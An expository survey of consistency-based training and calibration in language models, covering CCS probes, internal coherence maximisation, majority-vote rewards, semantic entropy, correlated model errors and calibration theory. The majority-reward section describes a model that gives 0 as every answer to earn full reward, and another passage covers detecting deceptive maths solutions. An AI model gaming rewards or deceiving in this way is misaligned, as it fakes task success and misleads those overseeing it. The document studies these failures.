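Witnesses' reports can also lose their independence without anyone coaching the witnesses. Suppose the ten suspects are five pairs of brothers, and the culprit wore his brother's distinctive coat. Witnesses name the culprit 40% of the time, as before, but now name his brother the other 60%. One report still gives the named man a 0.4 probability of guilt. Two matching reports lower it to 0.31 and three to 0.23, because all the mistaken witnesses now name the same man. The reports read the same as in the original case,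 where three matching reports gave a probability of 0.96, so an investigator has to find out about the coat to tell the cases apart.

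## Consistency as a training signal and an error check in language models

A language model can easily answer the same question thousands of times, in many wordings. When nobody has an answer key, researchers use agreement among those answers instead. They train models towards answers that agree, and they treat disagreement as a warning that an answer may be wrong. But the answers come from a single model, or from several models that learned from similar text, so they are far from independent.

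### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what a model knows without relying on what it writes. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe on the model's internal activations without any labels. It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers record the activations for both texts, then subtract the average for all "Yes" texts from the first and the average for all "No" texts from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe gives each text a probability of being true, and training minimises the average of

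[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't sum to one. A probe could satisfy it by assigning 50% to everything, so the second term discourages that. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels was right 83.7% of the time. When the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the CCS probe's did not. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so the researchers used labels to pick the more accurate choice, although they describe a way to avoid this in principle.

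Many other properties satisfy the same equation. For example, a probe has zero loss if it gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when a question has an even number of words, and the reverse when the number is odd. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that this works for any property that sorts questions into two groups. The loss therefore can't single out truth, and what the probe finds depends on which property is most prominent in the activations.

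They tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using positive and negative film reviews. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many CCS probes identified the random word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. The researchers acknowledge that these probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. In a third experiment, the prompt's examples showed Alice classifying texts correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while still doing well on other topics.

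A standard statistical method that ignores the consistency requirement made predictions similar to those of CCS, which suggests that the requirement contributed little. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter consistency requirements would solve the problem. To predict what different people write, a language model needs to represent what they believe, and a simulated person's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. Even a perfect probe for the model's own beliefs would return falsehoods if the model had learned them in training.

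### Internal coherence maximisation

A later method searches for labels instead of a direction in the activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a pretrained model and a set of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest value of

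score = α × mutual predictability − contradictions.

To compute mutual predictability, the model predicts the label of each claim after reading all the other claims with their labels, and the algorithm adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. A contradiction is a pair of labels that can't both be right, such as "true" for two different answers to one problem. The weight α was between 20 and 50 in the experiments.

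Suppose there are four claims: 7 + 5 is 12, 7 + 5 is 13, 8 + 6 is 14, and 8 + 6 is 15. The probabilities below are invented, and α is 20.

| Claims labelled true | Probability of each label, given the others | Mutual predictability | Contradictions (each pair counts twice) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 14 | 95% | −0.21 | 0 | −4.1 |
| 13 and 15 | 80% | −0.89 | 0 | −17.9 |
| 12 and 15 | 50% | −2.77 | 0 | −55.5 |
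| All four | 97% | −0.12 | 4 | −6.4 |

Labelling everything "true" is the most predictable choice, and it is rejected only because it produces contradictions. The second labelling consistently follows a false rule, that each sum is one more than the correct value. It contains no contradictions and is rejected only because the correct rule is more natural for this model.

Trying every possible labelling would take too long, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

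1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of relabelling the pair and keeps the best.
4. It accepts the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, but less often for large drops and late in the search. This helps it escape from a poor early labelling.

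The researchers then trained the model on the finished labels. The table compares its accuracy with the results of training on other labels and with CCS.

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | Ordinary human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution right? | 77.0% | 78.1% | | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | | 65.5% | 53.0% |
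| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | | |

People were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so human labellers could not have taught the ability that the method drew out. In the task on helpful replies, each human training label came from one person, while each test answer was the majority view of four. Wen and colleagues also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one using a reward model trained on ICM labels and the other using a reward model trained on high-quality human labels. A reward model that Anthropic uses in production scored the two assistants equally on average. The assistant trained using ICM labels scored higher on chat and safety, and the other scored higher on mathematics and code.

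The result on misconceptions is encouraging, since these falsehoods must have appeared many times in the model's training text. But people have also debunked most of them in print, and the test, published in 2021, may itself have been in the training text. The researchers could not check this for the Llama models they used.

ICM's results were only moderately worse when its search started with entirely wrong labels, so most of the information must come from the pretrained model. ICM fails when nothing in the pretrained model favors the intended concept. In one test, the "better" of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

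### Coherence as a short description

Why should a model improve by agreeing with itself? In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the answer is that the model already contains information from its training, and searching for jointly probable answers makes better use of it. The paper defines the coherence of a set of answers as

log₂ P(first answer) + log₂ P(second, given the first) + log₂ P(third, given the first two) + …

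This sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole set. Without its minus sign, it is the number of bits needed to write the set down in a code designed for that model. A set with high coherence therefore has a short description.

In an example from the paper, a model of people's tastes gives a 30% chance that someone has mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips are each more popular, at 35%, but the chance that someone has both is only 17.5%. The mayonnaise pair takes 1.74 bits to describe and the mustard and ketchup pair takes 2.51, so the mayonnaise pair is more coherent. Choosing the most popular sauce for each food separately could miss the more coherent pair.

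Coherence measured as the logarithm of the statements' joint probability differs from the mutual support that philosophers discuss. A list of unrelated truisms scores high on this measure because each item is probable by itself. Subtracting the logarithms of the separate probabilities removes that advantage and leaves the logarithm of Shogenji's coherence measure.

Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a learner that also has some correct labels. It chooses its answers by trading off agreement with *N* labelled examples against the length of the description. If the model needs *L* bits to describe the right answers, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

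accuracy ≥ 1 − √( (4*L* + 2 log₂ *e* + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / *N* ).

With 10,000 labelled examples and δ at 5%, the guaranteed accuracy is about 80% if the right answers take 100 bits, but only about 10% if they take 2,000 bits. At 3,000 bits, the formula gives no guarantee. The number of bits depends on the prior, the probabilities the model assigns before this search begins. A prior close to the process that generates the right answers needs few bits to describe them, and a further theorem shows that it maximises a lower limit on accuracy in the worst case.

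The researchers propose the pretrained model as the best available prior because it has learned from the largest sample. But it has learned to predict text, and the most common answers in text may be false. Suppose 40% of the text on a subject follows the true theory and 60% follows one false theory, and the model assigns those probabilities to the two complete sets of answers. The true set then takes 1.32 bits to encode and the false set 0.74, so the false set counts as more coherent. A model that sampled its answers would follow the true theory 40% of the time, whereas one that selected the most coherent set would never follow it. If the other 60% were scattered among many unrelated errors, the true set would be the most coherent. Scattered falsehoods in training text likewise do little damage to a model's answers.

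In the case with two theories, a few correct labels would reverse the choice, since the descriptions differ by less than one bit. But the popular methods use no labels at this stage. Qiu and colleagues only conjecture that, without labels, optimising coherence alone is equivalent to the procedure in their theorem, and they assume that the examples behind the prior are correct. If those examples misled the model, their errors carry over into the result of the search.

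One objection to optimising for coherence is that it could settle on a conspiracy theory. The paper replies that most such theories contradict the pretraining data. This reply works where the data are mostly sound. The paper adds that false ideologies have usually failed because they conflicted with new observations, but those observations are evidence from outside the original system. The paper leaves open whether the available signals are enough to identify one best set of beliefs.

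In one of the paper's preliminary experiments, a judge with only 0.6 billion parameters compared honest and deceptive solutions to hard mathematics problems, all written by GPT-5. The judge gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read them separately, but the measure based on how well solutions support one another favoured the honest ones. The researchers suggest that a deceptive argument must avoid truths that would expose it, so it fits badly with solutions to related problems. They also claim that making many statements jointly plausible amounts to telling the truth, but that can't hold in general, because a judge with false beliefs would find the truth implausible. They note that the deceptive solutions came from a prompt asking for convincing errors, so other kinds of deception may look different.

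In another experiment, a model with one billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems based on its other answers. Over 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires an answer key. Early versions of the method sometimes collapsed into a narrow set of coherent but poor answers, so the researchers drew half of the revisions from the model's original predictions.

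### Tests closer to real use

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that standard benchmarks make these methods look safer than they are. In most benchmarks, truth is the most prominent feature, right and wrong examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these properties. They tested CCS, similar probes, and a less compute-intensive substitute for ICM in which a model repeatedly relabels examples in its prompt. They also tested probes trained on easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger.

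One test made another feature prominent by stating in the prompt that a professor favoured one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense by less than two. Nearly all the methods sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the question in the prompt was which statements were factually correct.

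Imbalance in the training data matters when the thing to detect is rare. One dataset contained sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUC above 0.75. A probe trained only on the easy questions reached 0.87 with a large model but 0.67 with a smaller one. CCS did significantly worse on mathematics solutions when all the training examples were correct but, surprisingly, not when all were wrong.

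To test the methods on questions without a determinate answer, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics. The researchers measured the share of the total spread in scores that came from the mathematics. A share of 50% means the method was as confident about the politics as about the mathematics. Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUC above 0.8, but none of the unsupervised or easy-question methods reached a share of 60%.

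Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining many probes into an ensemble would help, because truth might be one of several prominent features. They combined up to 256 probes, weighting each either by its agreement with the group or by its success on the easy questions. One type of ensemble was the only method that followed factual correctness more than political leaning on the politicians' statements. Overall, though, ensembles were only somewhat more robust to misleading features and did not reliably solve any of the three problems.

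The study did not test ICM with further training, so its figures don't directly measure the method behind the strongest results. The figures may also overstate how well CCS works, since the researchers again used labels to decide which side of a probe meant "true". Canavan and colleagues warn that such a method could fail in real use without anyone noticing, because people would use it precisely when they had no labels.

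### Rewarding the majority answer

The simplest consistency signal is a majority vote among a model's own answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers each unlabelled question many times, and each answer receives a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. *TTRL* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that it worked nearly as well as training on the correct answers, and that the trained model even outperformed a majority vote of the original model's answers.

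*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard argument for voting. If each answer is right with probability *p* above 50%, independently of the others, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of votes grows. With *p* at 60%, a majority of 15 votes is right 79% of the time. But if there are only two possible answers and *p* is 40%, the majority is right 21% of the time, and adding votes lowers that figure further.

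Training a model on its own majority answer raises accuracy on questions where that answer is right and lowers it where that answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers each of 60 questions correctly 70% of the time. On each of 40 others, it gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its average accuracy rises from 54% to 60%, but its accuracy on the 40 questions falls from 30% to zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that rewarding majority answers drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 100%, whether or not that answer is right.

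Longer training can destroy the gains from majority rewards. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) trained models on mathematics with these rewards and tested them on unseen competition problems. Early in training, the method did about as well as training on correct answers, and at its peak it roughly doubled the original model's performance. Further training could then make performance collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also found that accuracy under majority rewards eventually fell sharply.

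This happens because a model can earn the reward without solving anything. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also gave 0 as the maximum speed of a wheel, after deriving the correct formula. All its attempts received the full reward because they all ended in 0.

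A fast rise in agreement among a model's answers may be a warning sign before this point. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to competition problems came to agree much faster under majority rewards than under rewards for correctness. But agreement also rises in successful runs, so a rise alone doesn't show that something has gone wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that researchers have not settled when training without labels works.

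The most dependable remedies use evidence besides the model's own answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* recommends stopping training when accuracy peaks on a small set of questions with known answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a false but popular answer gains votes with each round of training, and how checking answers with an outside tool can correct the result. Where no tool can check the answer, stricter voting rules can exclude weak majorities, but not an error that the model makes nearly every time.

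### Semantic entropy

Disagreement among a model's answers can also serve as a warning to its users. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen and colleagues presented in the journal *Nature* in 2024, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The system asks a question several times and groups the answers, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. If a share *pᵢ* of the answers falls in group *i*, the entropy in bits is

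−Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

Suppose a user asks where a little-known painter was born. Out of ten answers, five mean Paris, three Lyon and two Nice. The entropy is 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46, or about 1.5 bits. If all ten answers mean Lyon, the entropy is zero, even if each uses different words. The answers must be grouped by meaning, because ten different wordings would otherwise count as ten different answers and give 3.3 bits.

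High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. The *Nature* paper calls the resulting errors confabulations, meaning false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. It excludes errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong. If the painter was born in Nice but most biographies give Lyon, all ten answers may also give Lyon, and the entropy will be zero.

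The check's usefulness therefore depends on the environment. Suppose a model gives 20 false answers to 100 questions, and the check catches every wavering error but no stable ones. If 12 errors waver, it catches 60% of all the errors. If the model learned from text with many popular myths, perhaps only two waver, and it catches 10%. Users would see fewer warnings in the second case and might conclude that the model was more reliable. The implanted falsehoods that survived a model's own scrutiny are likely to be stable errors.

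Training on majority answers also makes the check less useful. As training drives the most common answer's share towards 100%, the entropy falls towards zero on every question, including those the model gets wrong. A developer who rewards agreement therefore can't rely on it as independent evidence that the model is right.

### Errors that different models share

Asking several models instead of one helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42% on one public collection of test results and 60% on another, at least about double what the baselines predicted. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models tended to share more errors,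 as did models with characteristics in common, such as the company that built them.

The mistakes can be even more alike in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right at least 95% of the time.

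Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If *k* forecasts have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*.

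If the errors of three equally accurate forecasts have a correlation of 0.77, their average has about 0.85 times the error variance of a single forecast, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.2, three forecasts are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 would be equivalent to only 1.3. Some of this correlation may come from the events themselves rather than from shared training text, since every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

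Rates of shared wrong answers are hard to compare across studies because researchers use different denominators. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of shared wrong answers by the number of cases in which at least one model is wrong. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, both are wrong on 10%, and they give the same wrong answer on 6%. Their agreement by this measure is 6/30, or 20%, but dividing by only the cases in which both are wrong gives 6/10, or 60%.

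Shared errors also weaken the common practice of having one model grade another. Suppose the second model in this example grades the first model's answers and approves any that match its own. It approves the 70% that both models get right and the 6% that both get wrong in the same way, so about 8% of the approved answers (6 out of 76) are wrong. If the models' errors were independent and the questions had four options, the figure would be about 2%.

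A more accurate judge makes fewer errors that it could share with the model it grades, but the 2025 measurements suggest that its remaining errors are more likely to match those of other accurate models. Before relying on a judge, a developer needs to know how often it approves wrong answers from the specific model it will grade. Measuring this requires some questions whose answers are known independently of both models.

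## What calibration guarantees and what it does not

A developer who has some questions with trusted answers can also use them to check a model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence *c*,

P(answer is right | confidence is *c*) = *c*.

The probability refers to a stated distribution of questions. The definition concerns groups of answers, so it promises nothing about any single answer.

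### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers. The figures below are for an imaginary model that answered 1,000 questions.

| Confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
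|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 70% | 10 points | 2 points |
| 80% | 300 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 500 | 85% | 10 points | 5 points |
| All | 1,000 | 80.5% | | 7 points |

The model's mean confidence is 83.5%, only three points above its accuracy, because underconfidence in the first bin offsets some of the overconfidence in the last. Gaps in different bins don't cancel out in ECE, but gaps within a bin still can, so if the developer had put all the answers in one bin, the ECE would have been three points.

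Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that ECE estimates are also statistically biased. If the 80% bin holds only 25 answers, a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy in that bin would typically differ from 80% by about six points through chance alone. ECE counts such gaps as error in either direction, so small samples make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated.

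A language model's measured calibration depends on what counts as its confidence. This could be the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, a percentage it states, or the hedging in its prose. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly by another.

### Calibrated forecasts that say little

Kalai and Vempala note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a weather forecaster who always announces the yearly average chance of rain is calibrated. If it rains on 30% of days, a constant forecast of 30% has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but it doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

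The Brier score penalises such forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

Brier score = Σ *wₖ*(*fₖ* − *rₖ*)² − Σ *wₖ*(*rₖ* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

Here *wₖ* is the share of days with forecast *fₖ*, *rₖ* is the share of those days on which it rained, and *r* is the overall share of rainy days. The first term measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate wetter days from drier ones. The third measures the uncertainty of the weather, which no forecaster can change.

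| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and is calibrated | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Says 100% and 0% on those same days | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

Lower Brier scores are better, so the exaggerating forecaster beats the calibrated one who always says 30%. AUC can't detect the exaggeration because it depends only on how the forecasts rank the days. The Brier score depends on both calibration and resolution. Neither of the first two forecasters in the table scores 0, although both are perfectly calibrated. *Calibration Meets Reality* (Sinaga and Nair, 2025) mistakenly treats the score as a measure of calibration alone, describing 0 as perfect calibration and 1 as the worst.

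### Different cases with the same confidence

A calibrated model may give different confidence to some cases and still give the same confidence to groups in which its accuracy differs greatly. Suppose it gives 80% confidence to its diagnoses of 100 men and 100 women, and is right about all the men and 60 of the women. It is right about 160 of the 200 patients, or 80%, so it is calibrated on them as a whole. But a doctor who orders a second test only when confidence is below 75% will order none for these patients, even though 40% of the women have a wrong diagnosis.

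The grouping loss measures this problem. If *q* is the true chance that the model is right about a case, the grouping loss is the average squared difference between *q* and the mean of *q* among all cases with the same confidence. In the example, *q* is 100% for men and 60% for women, each 20 points from the mean, so the loss is 0.2², or 0.04. If the model stated these two figures instead, the Brier score for its confidence would fall from 0.16 to 0.12, and the ECE would stay at zero.

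Nobody can observe *q* for a single case, since the model is simply right or wrong about it. Developers can only compare groups of cases. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. A developer can achieve this by repeated correction:

1. Find a group and a confidence level where accuracy differs from confidence by more than a chosen tolerance.
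2. Shift the confidence of those cases by the size of the gap.
3. Repeat until no such gap remains.

This process must end, because each correction lowers the mean squared error. Correcting a gap of at least 10 percentage points that affects at least 5% of cases lowers the error by at least 0.05 × 0.1², or 0.0005. The error starts no higher than 1, so there can be at most 2,000 such corrections. In the medical example, a developer would find the problem at once if the list included men and women as groups, but might never find it if the list included only age groups.

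### Hidden regions of miscalibration

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for badly calibrated regions without starting from a list of groups. For each question with a known answer, they subtract the model's confidence from 1 if the model was right and from 0 if it was wrong. A single difference is mostly noise, so they average it over similar questions. A negative average means the model is overconfident in that region.

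A small network learns which questions count as similar. The training favours arrangements in which the local averages are far from zero, so that overconfident and underconfident cases don't cancel out. It also penalises arrangements that leave a question with too few neighbours, because the network could otherwise fit the noise by isolating every question. On artificial data with known errors in different regions, overall calibration looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimates of local error had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values.

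The researchers then tested 12 open models from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families on four sets of questions, for a total of 48 combinations. In 18 of these, the calibration error in the worst region was at least six percentage points higher than the overall error. That region contained 41% of the test questions on average, so the overall figure was misleading for a large part of the test. In other combinations, the models were overconfident almost everywhere, which an ordinary check would reveal. In several model families, calibration error varied more from region to region in larger models.

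These were base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. The method also needs answers that are either right or wrong. In one of the four sets, the "right" answer was the one of two replies that a person preferred, so calibration there means matching human preferences rather than facts.

Public evidence on the calibration of the newest assistants is scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every report gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. They also cite a 2026 finding that models trained as assistants are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. They think this partly explains why training models as assistants damages calibration.

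### Recalibration needs the right labels

A developer can often correct a model's overconfidence after training. In temperature scaling, the developer divides the log-odds of every answer by a single number *T*, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on a labelled sample. If *T* is 2, a confidence of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) falls to 81% (odds of √19 to 1, or about 4.4 to 1).

Recalibration methods such as temperature scaling adjust all answers with the same confidence in the same way, so they can't correct both overconfidence in one region and underconfidence in another at the same confidence level. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that temperature scaling and a more flexible method of the same kind improved calibration overall, but often made it worse on questions where it had been good. Adjusting confidence separately for each region reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident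 regions.

All these repairs fit the model to the distribution the labeled data came from. The X-ray predictor that relied on the lettering was already perfectly calibrated on its training data, so recalibrating it on that data would leave it just as overconfident at the new hospital.

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, studies this problem in medical imaging, where a hospital may ask a doctor to review only the images on which a model has low confidence. Standard recalibration assumes correctly labelled images from the hospital that will use the model. Penso reports that existing methods that don't use those labels often fail when images from the new setting differ greatly from those in the old one. His method estimates the model's accuracy in the new setting from its accuracy in the old one and the differences between the two. This can work if visible differences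 between the images predict the loss of accuracy, but not if the images look the same and their relation to illness has changed.

False labels can make recalibration inaccurate even without a distribution shift. If a random fifth of the labels are flipped, a model that is always right appears to be right 80% of the time, so recalibration wrongly lowers its confidence to 80%. Anyone who knows the flip rate can correct for this, and Penso does so with an estimated rate.

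Coherent errors are harder to correct because people may not know they exist. A model that gives 90% confidence to each of 100 popular myths will look calibrated if the answer key marks 90 of them as true. Forecasts can also match outcomes because they helped cause those outcomes, as with the retrained radiotherapy model.

### Why a calibrated language model must invent facts

Kalai and Vempala proved that a language model can make false statements because it is calibrated, even if all its training data is true. Calibration in their theorem applies to the statements a model generates, not to its stated confidence. A model is calibrated if, for every probability, the statements it generates with that probability together make up the same share of its output as they do of the text from which the training documents came.

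Suppose each of 1,000 training documents reports what somebody had for lunch, and 200 of them report a fact that appears in no other document. The share of such documents, here 20%, is the monofact rate. It estimates the chance that the next document will contain a new fact. We can see why by removing each document in turn and checking whether the other 999 contain its fact. They lack it in the 200 cases where the fact appeared only once. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

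A calibrated model must therefore give at least about 20% of its probability to lunches it hasn't read about. It can't tell which of these really happened, and imaginary lunches vastly outnumber real ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. Under the theorem's assumptions, with probability at least 99%,

rate of false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*,

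where *n* is the number of training documents. Take a million documents, a monofact rate of 20%, miscalibration of 5%, and a million possible falsehoods for every fact. The rate of false statements is then at least 20 − 5 − 0.03 − 0.7, or about 14.3%. No much stronger limit is possible in general, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model whose rate of false statements is no higher than the monofact rate.

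| Assumption | How real cases can differ |
|---|---|
| Documents come independently from one unchanging source | Websites copy one another, and the world changes |
| Documents contain only facts, and at most one each | Real text mixes facts and errors |
| Possible falsehoods far outnumber facts | A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer |
| All unread statements are equally likely to be true | Someone may eat the same lunch every day |
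| The model writes without a prompt | Users ask specific questions |

Kalai and Vempala relax the fourth assumption somewhat, but the theorem still covers only arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from patterns in the data. It doesn't explain errors in arithmetic, where a rule determines the answer even in cases the model has never seen. It also doesn't explain invented book titles well, since most real titles appear many times in training text. The researchers suggest that such errors may come from limits on how much a model can store.

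Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, stress that a "fact" in the theorem is any statement that the source of the training text can produce. A myth in the source counts as a fact, and a true statement that the source cannot produce counts as a falsehood. The theorem's lower limit therefore doesn't include the errors a model learns from false text.

### Replies to the theorem

Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. To illustrate, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

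They also explain why learning to predict text tends to produce this kind of calibration. If a model gave its more probable statements too much probability in total, scaling down all of those probabilities would lower its average loss, so training pushes the model to reduce them.

But Kalai and colleagues deny that every language model must invent facts. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, use a calculator for sums, and otherwise say "I don't know". Its output would not resemble ordinary text, so it would not be calibrated in the theorem's sense, though it could still be calibrated in the everyday sense if any confidence it stated matched its accuracy.

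Giving up calibration does not by itself stop a model from producing falsehoods. Das and Srivastava define "innovation" as the probability a model gives to statements absent from its training text. They prove that if facts are rare and all unread statements are equally likely to be true, then with high probability an innovating model also gives some probability to falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. More training text does not remove the problem if the model still innovates. A model can avoid the problem by only repeating what it has read. Outside this framework, it can also state new truths that follow from rules, such as sums nobody has written down.

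*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theorem's predictions. Miao and Kearns trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on lists of facts about films. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about zero to about 50%. They then trained small T5 and GPT-2 language models on invented biographies and deliberately made them less calibrated by repeating some of the examples.

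In one T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training cut false statements by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. Miscalibration therefore helps only if it moves probability towards facts that the model has learned well. The models were small and old by current standards. The paper lists Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers.

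### Can a forecaster vouch for its own calibration?

All the checks so far compare confidence with outcomes or labels. A forecaster might instead try to infer its calibration from its own beliefs. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster that obeys the axioms of probability must be certain that it will be calibrated in the long run.

Each day, Dawid's forecaster announces the chance of rain given everything observed so far, then learns whether it rained. Given the past, the forecaster expects the day's error, the outcome minus the forecast, to be zero on average. Over enough days, the average error almost certainly approaches zero. The same holds for any unending series of days, each chosen before its weather is known, such as all days with a forecast near 30%. The forecaster must therefore assign probability 1 to the claim that it will rain on about 30% of those days.

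However, this probability is the forecaster's own. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair will announce 50% before every toss and be certain that half the tosses will land heads in the long run. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the forecasts will always be 40 points too low. Even after 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, the forecaster must attribute the record to luck and still expect perfect calibration in the long run. A forecaster who had allowed for biased coins would soon announce about 90%.

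David Oakes proved in 1985 that no fixed forecasting rule, however open-minded, stays calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. In a simple version of the argument, it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so the forecasts in both groups are at least 50 percentage points from the actual frequency of rain.

A fixed rule computes each forecast from past weather, so the bad sequence is a particular list of wet and dry days, which could occur even though the weather doesn't react to forecasts. Its occurrence wouldn't contradict Dawid's theorem, because the forecaster gave that list a probability of zero.

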